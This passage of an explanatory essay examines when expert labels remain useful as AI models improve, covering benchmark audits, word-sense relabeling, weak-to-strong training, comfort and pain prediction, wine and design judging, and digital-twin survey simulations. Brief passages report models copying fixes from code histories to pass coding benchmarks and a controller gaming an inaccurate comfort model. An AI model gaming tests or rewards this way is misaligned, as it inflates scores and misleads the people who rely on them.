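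Word senses therefore seem to be matters of fact only down to a certain level of detail. The writer of the microbe sentence meant the report, and a lexicographer who says otherwise is wrong. But there may be no fact about whether the court's "evidence" was the everyday or the legal kind. If one more lexicographer had chosen the legal sense, it would be the correct answer in the test. At this level of detail, the majority's labels partly define the target, and a model could improve only by learning to predict which sense the majority will choose.

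### Wrong answers and faulty tests

Audits of mathematics and programming benchmarks have found even higher error rates. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems. After second reviews of a random subsample, Epoch AI reported that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. The June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

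SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew this advice in July after a similar audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

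| Benchmark | Items reviewed | How reviewers chose them | Faulty items | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 363 of 4,917 | GPT-5.5 disputed the label | 267 (211 relabeled, 56 removed) | 5% |
| FrontierMath | Whole collection of 350 | No selection | 147 (135 corrected, 12 removed) | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 often failed | About 82 (59.4% of those reviewed) | 16% |
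| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 286 of 731 | Automated filter | 200 (AI agents with a researcher) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |

The last column is a lower limit wherever reviewers checked only suspect items, since the unchecked items may also contain errors. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified applies to its most suspicious problems and is weak evidence about a typical one. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user of the forum LessWrong claims to have audited all of SWE-Bench Pro and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, but this figure is unverified.

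Expert review had not prevented these problems. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove unfair tests, and three engineers checked every problem in it. The two FrontierMath error rates may not count exactly the same faults, but the rise from 5% to 42% suggests that the mathematicians missed most of what the later review found. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, models' scores rose after the correction but their ranking stayed much the same.

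A faulty test is different from a labeler's misjudgment. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, users wanted a tool called pyreverse to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A model can do what the users wanted and still fail because it gave its function another name. The project's developers reasonably wrote that test to check their own change, and the error was using it to grade other solutions. Fixing this requires a different test, whereas more careful labelers could have corrected the word "study".

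Faulty tests can also make scores too high. Some SWE-Bench Pro tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents and a researcher. Audits that start from models' failures tend to miss such tests, because the models have passed them.

### How to tell that a model is better than the experts

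The word-sense study used lexicographers' verdicts as the final standard. Those verdicts can show that GPT-5.5 was more accurate than the earlier annotators, but not that it was more accurate than the lexicographers. GPT-5.5 matched the lexicographers' majority on 66.1% of the 307 suspect items that stayed in the test. A word's meaning can't be measured the way a meal can be weighed, so no such measurement can settle who was right about the rest. To show that a model is more accurate than the best experts, researchers need a check that does not depend on expert opinion.

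Later outcomes can provide an independent check, as in the pancreatic cancer study, where REDMOD found more of the future cancers than the radiologists did. Showing that it reads scans better also requires comparing how often each raised false alarms among patients who stayed healthy, because a model that flagged everyone would detect every cancer. A diagnosis two years later doesn't prove that the scan contained a visible sign, so a radiologist who reported seeing nothing unusual may have described some scans accurately, even though predicting that those patients would not develop cancer was wrong.

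Laboratory tests give quicker answers. A blood culture can contradict a doctor's suspicion of an infection, much as the weighed ingredients contradicted the dietitians. But some laboratory results still contain a human label. A biopsy often settles whether a patient has cancer, but a pathologist usually has to read it.

A computer can check a program in seconds by running it, but the reliability of the result depends on the tests. Models can also pass without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested on SWE-bench Verified could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some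 tasks, so those tasks were probably in the models' training data.

Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems in Lean. Epoch AI took 50 of the statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. No mathematician needs to check a proof that passes, but someone must still confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended problem. Epoch AI says that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs it has published for its own solutions.

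These checks cover only part of what experts do. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI accepts unsolved problems into another collection only if a computer can verify the solutions. The clearest evidence that models outperform experts will therefore come from questions with easy, reliable checks. That evidence won't show whether models have overtaken experts on other questions.

### Strong models with weak teachers

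If experts can't always recognize the right answer, can their labels still train a model that is better than they are? In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small model in the role of the expert. They trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained the much more capable GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. They also trained GPT-4 on correct labels to find out how well it could do. The result is the share of the gap that the student closes:

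performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, and GPT-4 reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, GPT-4 has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. When Burns and colleagues added an incentive for GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, far above its teacher's. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would choose, ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

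GPT-4 probably had much of the necessary knowledge already, and the weak labels indicated which task to perform. This would explain why it could avoid copying many of the teacher's mistakes. But the experiment may overstate how well this would work with human teachers. A small model's errors can be unfamiliar to a large model, which may imitate human errors more easily because its training data includes millions of pages of them.

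*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) suggests that human labels are sometimes unnecessary. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model search for a consistent set of labels that it could predict from one another, and then trained it on those labels. On tasks such as checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers. But the method failed when the researchers arbitrarily defined better poems as those that mention the sun. The model had no basis for inferring this definition, so a person would have had to supply it.

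By 2026, models were correcting the labels used to train earlier systems. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 word senses in SemCor, the standard training collection, for $866. It disagreed with the human label on 21.3% of them. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels, changing nothing else, and their scores on the original human-labeled test rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points. This suggests that the new labels didn't mainly reflect GPT-5.5's peculiarities, which should have made the retrained systems agree with human annotators less often.

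Such an outside test matters, because relabeling can make data more predictable without making it more correct. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, showed language models a text together with its emotion or morality label and asked them to label the text. If a model gave a different label despite having seen the first one, its own label replaced the original. Smaller systems then performed better on the corrected data, and human evaluations supported the corrections. But these are questions on which reasonable people differ, so part of the improvement could come from labels that are more uniform. (The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.)

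### Why some expert labels remain useful

An expert who is less accurate than a model can still correct some of its errors if she makes different ones. A majority of the lexicographers rejected GPT-5.5's answer on about a third of the 307 disputed items that stayed in the word-sense test. A developer who had accepted all of GPT-5.5's objections would have introduced new errors, at least by the lexicographers' standard.

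This benefit shrinks as models improve. Suppose that on 1,000 items, a future model makes one error and an expert makes 20, all on different items. They disagree on 21 items, and the expert is right about only one. Replacing the model's answers with hers would raise the number of errors from one to 20. Her disagreements can still show where to look for errors, provided someone can settle those 21 cases another way. GPT-5.5's objections had the same role in the word-sense audit.

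Models haven't reached this level on every task. At WordNet's full level of detail, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude agreed with the lexicographers less than the lexicographers agreed with one another. Average agreement was about 0.55 between models and lexicographers and 0.60 among lexicographers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After Philippov and colleagues merged similar senses, there was no significant difference. The remaining gap concerns distinctions that the experts apply unreliably, so it is unclear how much a better model could gain by closing it.

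In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) gave 24 linguistics students a task that needs more training. The students decided whether sentences from TED talks expressed an evaluation, and whether it concerned feelings, people's behavior or the quality of things. They often disagreed, partly because of tiredness, limited English and unclear instructions. A senior linguist labeled 440 sentences as the standard for testing the models. After additional training, a language model reached an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 penalizes both missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 1).

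That may be good enough to replace the students, but not the senior linguist. For example, the models and the human standard never marked the same sentence as ambiguous. Since her labels were the standard, the study can't show whether a model could label more accurately than she does. More capable models will probably match her more often. But if her reading of the theory determines what counts as a judgment of behavior, her labels partly define the categories, and somebody would still have to define them even with better models.

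Experts can also judge some answers that they couldn't have produced. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Experts can keep this advantage even as models become much more capable, because the difficulty of checking depends on the problem and on how the answer is written. When the check is this mechanical, a computer can do it, and the expert only has to make sure that it is the right check. Many answers are harder to verify. Epoch AI says that verifying proofs in ordinary language is extremely labor-intensive, and the errors in FrontierMath suggest that mathematicians can overlook mistakes even in problems they have reviewed. As models' answers become longer and more subtle, experts will fall behind unless the models write them in a form that people or computers can check.

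The word-sense results partly contradict another common reason for consulting experts, which is to get rare cases right. SemCor's annotators seem to have chosen each word's most common sense too often, and GPT-5.5's labels were more useful than theirs for less common senses. The systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on test items where the correct sense was not the one WordNet lists first, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the others.

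An expert's advantage in a rare case lasts longer if she has seen something the model has no record of. A doctor who examines the first patients with a new disease can report symptoms that no model, however capable, could work out from older records. A better model may soon interpret her notes more accurately than she does, but her label would still be valuable for what she observed, even if her diagnosis was not. An instrument may eventually record those symptoms too.

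However capable a model becomes, its answers still need a check that does not depend on the model. A model that reviews its own answers can miss the same error twice, and other models may make that error too. Where a later diagnosis, a measurement or a verified proof is available, it is usually a better check than an expert's opinion. Experts are still useful where outcomes take years or no instrument exists, although their labels become too inaccurate to measure small improvements once models are well ahead of them. Experts also decide what the checks should cover. A pathologist who reads biopsies for a study may supply only a few hundred labels, but one systematic mistake in them would distort the score of every model the study compares.

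## Field studies of comfort, pain and taste

No laboratory test can show whether an office worker is too warm, the way a biopsy can show that a radiologist overlooked a tumor. ASHRAE, an American engineering society whose standards many building designers follow, defines thermal comfort as the "condition of mind that expresses satisfaction with the thermal environment". A thermometer measures only one cause of that condition, so researchers have to ask people about their comfort to find out how well a formula or model predicts it.

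### Predicting how warm a room feels

The Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed the best-known formula from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, most of them students. Its six inputs are air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, how warmly people are dressed and how much heat their bodies produce at their level of activity. The formula calculates how far a body would be from balancing its heat gains and losses, and converts the result into a *predicted mean vote* (PMV), the average answer that a group should give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A second formula converts the PMV into a percentage of dissatisfied people, assuming that anyone who votes 2 or 3 in either direction is dissatisfied.

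Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, checked both formulas against a database of more than 50 field studies from around the world. The database contained 56,771 votes paired with a PMV. Rounded to the nearest point on the scale, the PMV matched the person's vote 34% of the time. It was off by about one point on average and explained only 8% of the variation in the votes. Since 23,035 of the votes were "neutral", a formula that always predicted "neutral" would have been right about 41% of the time.

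The PMV also exaggerates. When Cheung and colleagues grouped the votes by PMV, the averages roughly followed this line:

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

When the formula gives a PMV of 3 (hot), the average vote is only about 1.4, closer to "slightly warm". When it predicted "cold", it was right 7% of the time, half as often as a random guess among the seven answers. One likely reason is that people in real buildings can put on a sweater, which the formula accounts for only if somebody records it. The formula did worst in homes, where it was right 25% of the time and people have the most freedom to adapt.

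Fanger designed the PMV for groups rather than individuals, but the group averages were also about one point away from its prediction. Part of the error probably comes from the inputs, because field researchers often have to guess how much heat a person's clothes keep in. Still, a simple model that used only air temperature was more accurate on this database.

Feeling cold is also different from being uncomfortable. Among people in tropical climates who said they felt cold, the second formula's estimate of the share who would find the temperature unacceptable was 59 percentage points too high. These people had reported their own sensations, so predicting sensations better wouldn't have removed the error. Like the feature labels for the school lunches, a vote on how warm a room feels can be an accurate label of the wrong target, so an engineer who wants to know whether people are comfortable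 has to ask them about comfort.

### Learning one person's votes

A *personal comfort model* is trained on one person's comfort votes. For *Personal comfort models based on a 6-month experiment* (2022), Tartarini, Schiavon and colleagues had 20 people in Singapore report on a smartwatch, about six times a day for 180 days, whether they would prefer to be cooler, warmer or neither. Sensors recorded skin temperature, heart rate and the conditions in the participants' homes and workplaces. The researchers excluded some votes, including those given outdoors, during exercise or with a badly fitted watch, which left 13,073. They trained several kinds of model for each person.

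The median score was 0.78 for all but one kind of model. Because each vote was one of three options, this means that the models predicted about 78% of the votes correctly. They scored about 37% higher than the PMV, although Tartarini and colleagues warn that they recorded clothing and activity only roughly and had to assume the air speed. Scores ranged from 0.56 for one participant to 0.99 for another. On average, accuracy stopped improving after about 300 votes, which would take about seven weeks to collect at six a day.

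High accuracy is easier to reach for some people than for others. One participant, who was always in rooms above 27.5°C when he voted, asked to be cooler 98% of the time. A model could be 98% accurate for him by always predicting that vote, without learning anything about his skin temperature or the weather.

This problem proved serious for *cohort comfort models*, which were proposed as a way to avoid weeks of voting by using the votes of similar people. A new occupant fills in a personality questionnaire or gives as little as one comfort vote, and the model then treats her as a member of the group she resembles. The original study reported that this improved predictions by an average of 8% for about half the people in one dataset. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on that dataset and on new data from 72 people who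 had worn smartwatches for four weeks. Matias Quintana, who led the original study, co-authored the replication.

The cohort models did no better than always predicting the most common answer. On a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, they did worse than guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer was. Hirsch and colleagues also found that information from the test data had leaked into the training in the original study. They had few votes per person, especially of the rarer kinds, so a larger experiment might still find useful groups. For now, there is no good evidence that a personality questionnaire can replace a person's own votes about the temperature.

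### When the votes stop

Tartarini and colleagues tested their Singapore models on 100 randomly chosen votes per person, many of them from the same weeks as the training votes or from earlier weeks. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a building manager could collect votes for two months and then rely on the model. In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding test. They keep each person's votes in order, train on the first 70%, use the next 10% to adjust the model and test it on the last 20%.

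Even this division doesn't show how quickly a model gets worse. Researchers would have to stop training on a fixed date, keep collecting votes for testing and compare the accuracy a week, a month and a year later. Accuracy would probably decline faster in some places than in others. Singapore is hot all year, whereas a model trained in Vienna from June to August would have no votes from a cold January morning. A new medicine or a move to a desk by the window could also change a person's votes. Tartarini and colleagues consider the ability to retrain personal models as people encounter new conditions a major advantage, but retraining requires new votes. Without new votes, the manager also can't check whether the model is out of date.

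People's behavior can provide some of the missing information. REHVA, a federation of European heating and ventilation associations, describes a study in which office workers could heat or cool their own seats. Models trained on this behavior, survey answers and room measurements predicted people's votes with 73% accuracy, compared with 53% for conventional formulas. But Tartarini and colleagues report that some people turned on the seat heating to relieve back pain. The controls recorded only that the seat was on, so learning the reason required asking people.

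Ihianle and colleagues use predicted comfort to train a controller. Their personal models estimate the probability that someone wants to be cooler, warmer or neither, and the controller learns to choose temperature changes that raise predicted comfort. The comfort model has the same role as a reward model in chatbot training. If it wrongly predicts that a person likes 19°C, the controller will learn to make her cold, and its score will go up. The experiment was a simulation without measured indoor temperatures, and they present it as a basis for later work with physically tested systems. A real test would have to include votes from people in the cooled rooms.

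### Pain scores and knee X-rays

Pain is also a felt state, but mispredicting it can have worse consequences than making an office too cold. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that is. Because resemblance is enough, someone can be in pain even if doctors find no damage. The IASP adds that one cannot infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons, and that a "person's report of an experience as pain should be respected".

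The note covers how doctors should respond to a patient's report of pain, and leaves open whether she could be mistaken about what she feels. A doctor can respect a report without treating it as infallible. If a patient reports severe pain, he can ask whether she understood the scale, but he can't reject the report just because the X-ray looks normal.

Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis by looking for signs such as bony spurs and a narrower gap between the bones. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage in the knee that the grades don't measure.

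In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the patients' own pain scores as labels instead of radiologists' grades. They calculated how much of the racial gap in reported pain was explained by the network's predictions and how much by the radiologists' grades. Each measure of severity accounts for the part of the gap that disappears when comparing only patients with the same severity on that measure.

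The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%. If Black patients' scores were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be about 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 among patients with the same predicted pain. Pierson and colleagues found similar results for patients with lower incomes or less education. They conclude that much of these patients' extra pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grades miss.

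A network trained on the grades would have learned to detect the signs that radiologists look for. It could have become more consistent than any radiologist and still have missed the same damage. The patients couldn't read an X-ray, but their pain scores showed which knees hurt, so the network could learn how those knees looked different from others. A pain score defines the target when the question is how much pain the patient feels. In this study, it was also evidence about a physical fact that neither the patient nor her doctor knew.

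Pierson and colleagues also found that the network's ability to explain the gap depended on having patients of different races and incomes in the training data. Each patient may be the best source on her own pain, but a sample of mostly white, well-off patients can leave out kinds of damage that other patients have.

The network might respond to features that are more common in Black patients but don't cause pain. Higher predictions for those patients would then reduce the unexplained gap without revealing any damage, so it is important to check whether the predictions also distinguish more painful from less painful knees within each group. 57% of the gap remained unexplained, so causes outside the knee, or damage that X-rays don't show, may still be important.

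*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* notes that Pierson and colleagues developed their algorithm to remedy health disparities. It contrasts this with research that used algorithms to detect unfair treatment, including a study of software for allocating health resources. That software measured need by health costs, which disadvantaged Black patients because less money had been spent on them than on other patients who were equally sick. Even if the cost records were accurate, they were the wrong label for how sick a patient was.

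*Chronic Pain Identification Through Electronic Records (C-PICTURE)*, a study protocol by researchers in Scotland, describes an algorithm that will search doctors' records for people with chronic pain. The researchers will compare its results with professionally reviewed medical notes and with patients' own reports, which they call arguably the most accurate representation of what the patients experience. If they used the notes alone, they would count it as an error when the algorithm correctly identified someone whose doctor never recorded her pain.

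### Patients who cannot report, or have reason not to

Newborn babies and many people with advanced dementia can't give a pain score. According to the IASP notes listed in LHSC's *What is pain?*, speech is only one of several behaviors that express pain, and a human or animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain. If a nurse judges a baby's pain from its face and movements, her label estimates a fact, because her answer doesn't change how the baby feels. Another nurse or a camera-based system might estimate the pain more accurately.

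However, it is hard to find out whether the camera is better. Developers could test it on adults who can describe their pain, but an expression that indicates severe pain in an adult may mean something else in a newborn. Checking whether the signs weaken after a painkiller would also provide useful evidence, although a drug that made the baby sleepy might relax its face without removing the pain. More capable models can combine such clues better than a nurse can, but a newborn cannot report its pain to show whether the model or the nurse is right.

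Other patients can report their pain but have a reason to misreport it. Someone claiming compensation for an injury might exaggerate, while a warehouse worker who fears losing her job might say her back is fine. *Psychosocial and demographic factors influencing pain scores of patients with knee osteoarthritis* mentions compensation claims as a possible influence but didn't examine them. It found higher pain scores among patients without health insurance, and suggests low income and a feeling of helplessness as possible reasons.

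Higher scores in such a group don't show that its members exaggerate. The X-ray study is evidence against exaggeration as the explanation for at least part of the difference. If poorer patients gave higher numbers for the same pain, a network given only their knee X-rays should have had little success predicting the extra points. But the study can't show whether any particular patient was sincere.

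Incentives can also change after a model goes into use. If patients learn that a score of 7 gets them an operation and a 6 doesn't, some whose pain is a 6 will report a 7. A model that keeps learning from these scores would predict what people say when they want surgery. The target is still the patients' pain, and their reports are better evidence of it when they have nothing to gain by changing them. Hospitals could reduce the problem by collecting some reports in confidence, with no effect on treatment or payment, and using only those to check the model.

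### Wine judges who taste the same bottle three times

Comfort and pain can change within minutes, so a different answer an hour later may be just as accurate as the first. Wine from one bottle changes much less during a tasting, which makes it easier to test whether a judge is consistent. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports such a test, run from 2005 to 2008. Panels of four expert judges each tasted 30 wines, and some of the samples were the same wine, poured three times from one bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

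Only about 10% of the judges gave all three samples scores within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked.

A second paper by Hodgson, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (2009), proposed a minimum standard for expertise, a weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores. Weighted kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met this standard.

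Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences in how the wine tasted. The second sample might follow a very sweet wine, or come when the judge is tired. If the target is her enjoyment of each sip, bronze and gold could both be correct. But competitions award medals to wines, and a shopper who sees a gold medal wants to know about the wine itself, so for that purpose the differences are label noise.

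Repeated tastings make it possible to separate this noise from lasting differences in taste. Following the formula of Chew and colleagues, one can divide the score that judge i gives to wine j on occasion t into three parts:

score(i, j, t) = μ(j) + δ(i, j) + ε(i, j, t)

Here μ is the wine's average appeal to judges, δ is this judge's lasting deviation from that average (perhaps she dislikes oak), and ε is a momentary error, independent between tastings. When the same judge scores a wine twice, μ and δ cancel, so the difference between the two scores has variance 2σ_ε². When two judges with independent tastes score it once each, only μ cancels, and the variance is 2(σ_δ² + σ_ε²).

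Suppose that a judge's two scores for the same wine typically differ by 4 points, and two judges' scores by 5. Squaring gives 16 = 2σ_ε² and 25 = 2(σ_δ² + σ_ε²), so the momentary variance σ_ε² is 8 and the lasting variance σ_δ² is 4.5. Almost two thirds of the variance in scores for the same wine therefore comes from individual judges' inconsistency. A competition could reduce that part by having each judge taste every wine several times and averaging the scores. A judge who dislikes oak would still give oaky wines low scores, and the organizers would have to decide whether her taste should count.

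### Designers who disagree

People who judge an item only once may disagree because their tastes differ or because they are inconsistent. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 professional designers to choose the better screen in each of 600 pairs of AI-generated smartphone screens. Each designer judged every pair once. On average, two designers agreed 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins and media players (54% to 57%).

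This level of agreement doesn't show that the designers had different tastes. If all 20 had exactly the same taste but picked the wrong screen a quarter of the time, two of them would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Peng and colleagues found almost exactly that figure. Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group nearly evenly. Some preferred light screens because they were easy to read, while others thought dark ones looked more premium. Some liked large images, which others found distracting. These reasons suggest lasting differences in taste, but the designers could see their earlier choices as they wrote, so they may have found reasons for choices they had made almost at random.

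Better evidence comes from models that predicted each designer's choices. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each designer on 360 of that designer's choices and tested it on another 120. These personal models predicted 60.2% of the choices correctly. A pooled model trained on all 20 designers' choices had 20 times as much data but predicted only 57.5%. If the designers had differed only through random slips, the pooled model should have done better, because slips average out in a larger dataset. Its lower accuracy suggests that some of their disagreement was stable.

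The personal models' advantage was small, at about three more correct predictions out of 120. When the models also had to predict whether a designer would call a screen "better" or "much better", the pooled model did best, with 41% correct compared with 34%. Two designers agreed on 62.4% of all the pairs, so one colleague's choice would predict a designer's choice slightly better than a personal model trained on 360 of the designer's own choices.

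Better models could probably improve on 60%, but it isn't clear by how much. If a designer chooses the screen she usually prefers 60% of the time, a model that has learned her usual preferences perfectly can predict only 60% of her choices, and she will repeat her own choice only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If she repeated 82% of her choices, as the diner did with foods, the limit would be 90%. Peng and colleagues noticed that designers sometimes changed their minds while deciding, but they didn't ask anyone to compare the same two screens twice. Repeating 30 of the 600 pairs, the 5% that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for chatbot ratings, would have given a rough estimate of this limit.

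The comfort and design studies both support training a model on answers from the person whose answers it will predict. Pooled data is still useful when the model has few or no answers from that person. It is also the right data for predicting a group's average reaction, as long as the people who provided it resemble the group.

### What could show that a report is wrong

Reports about comfort, pain and taste differ in what could correct them. An office worker who chooses "cooler" in a survey is describing how she feels, but if she presses "cooler" on her thermostat, she is giving an instruction.

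| Report | Role | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker presses "cooler" for her own room | Final standard for what she is asking for | Her own correction, for example if she pressed the wrong button |
| A worker answers a comfort survey | Evidence of how she feels | A second answer, or strong evidence that she misread the question or her own state |
| A patient rates her knee pain at 7 | Evidence of how she feels | The same; a normal X-ray isn't enough |
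| A nurse rates a baby's pain | Estimate of how someone else feels | Other signs of pain, or the effect of treatment |
| A judge awards a wine gold as a guide for shoppers | Forecast of other people's reactions | Repeated tastings, then shoppers' own ratings |
| A designer picks a screen for an app | Forecast of other people's reactions | A test with the app's users |

Few of these reports are final in the strict sense, because people can be wrong about how they feel, like the man who didn't notice his own anger. But researchers still need comfort votes and pain scores to find out whether X-ray findings or skin sensor readings are related to pain or comfort at all.

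Professional judgments of taste are easier to replace when the professional is working for other people. Like the restaurant chain's taster, a designer whose client wants the screen that users find easier is predicting other people's reactions, and the client can check her prediction by giving each screen to half the users. But when she chooses a screen for her own phone, her own preference is the standard, whatever the model predicts or other users prefer.

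Suppose ten people share an office, and four want the room cooler, three want it warmer and three want no change. A perfect model could predict all ten votes at every temperature and find the setting with the fewest complaints. The ten people would still have to decide whether to choose that setting, take turns, or give more weight to a colleague whose joints hurt in the cold.

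## Models that predict or influence people's answers

A model of office comfort uses people's earlier votes about comfort to predict their later ones. But language models can try to predict a person's answer to almost any question. If their predictions became accurate enough, would anyone still need to ask the person?

A model that answers in place of a particular person is a *simulated respondent*, or *digital twin*. Researchers can build one without training a new model by giving a language model a description of the person, a question and its answer options, and telling it to answer as that person would. The simplest description is a few demographic facts, such as age, sex, race and political views. Others contain a paragraph the person wrote about themselves, their answers to earlier surveys or the transcript of a long interview. If the record is long, a search program can pick out the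 earlier answers most related to the new question.

### Interviews with a thousand people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate 1,052 American adults, based on interviews with them. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, the test and the games. The simulations matched about 69% of the participants' survey answers, while the participants repeated about 81% of their own.

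Park and colleagues combined these two figures into a measure called *normalized accuracy*:

normalized accuracy = share of her answers that the model matches / share of her answers that she repeats

Suppose the diner answers 100 survey questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. A simulation that matches 68 of her first answers has a normalized accuracy of 68/80, or 0.85, which is also the average that Park and colleagues reported. Dividing by her consistency is reasonable because no model can be expected to predict answers that she gives almost at random. But the simulation still got 32 of the 100 answers wrong, so the 0.85 shouldn't be read as the share of answers it got right.

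Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. In the earlier example, the diner repeated 82% of her answers about foods and a model that had learned her tastes matched 90% of them, so its normalized accuracy was about 1.1.

Easy guesses also score well on this measure. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. For 132 of the survey questions, they also calculated how often always choosing the sample's most common answer would be right. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The final column sets the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer at 0% and the participants' own consistency at 100%.

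| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 57.2% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 58.6% | 0.74 | 6% |
| Other survey answers | 68.0% | 0.86 | 50% |
| Interview | 68.2% | 0.87 | 51% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 71.8% | 0.91 | 68% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 78.8% | 1 | 100% |

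The demographic simulations had a normalized accuracy of 0.74, hardly better than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Using interviews and survey answers made the simulations clearly more accurate.

Some of this success came from looking up what people had already said in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question. Even so, participants had stated about 10% of the remaining answers in their interviews, and had stated or implied about 41%. For example, one participant told the interviewer that she usually votes in every election, which makes it easy to guess whether she voted in 2016. The interviews covered 70% of the answers about facts and behavior but only about a quarter of those about political, social and moral attitudes.

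These simulations therefore reduce the number of questions a person has to answer later, but she must first answer many. According to Park and colleagues, a simulated answer cost under one cent when the model had both the interview and the surveys, compared with about 12 cents for a participant's answer in the second round. The simulated price excludes the $60 that each participant received for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Asking is also cheap at 12 cents an answer, and by the value-of-asking formula, if the model is wrong 28% of the time, asking is worthwhile whenever a wrong guess would cost more than about 43 cents.

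### Digital twins on new questions

The General Social Survey mostly covers subjects that people discuss in a long interview about their lives. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Tianyi Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on less familiar subjects. (This is not the Peng who studied the designers.) They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions, on topics including their personality, reasoning and economic preferences, to take part in 19 new studies. The studies covered subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. A twin of each person answered the same questions.

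For each of 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one sixth of the scale, so its accuracy was 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers also tended to give high answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
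|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

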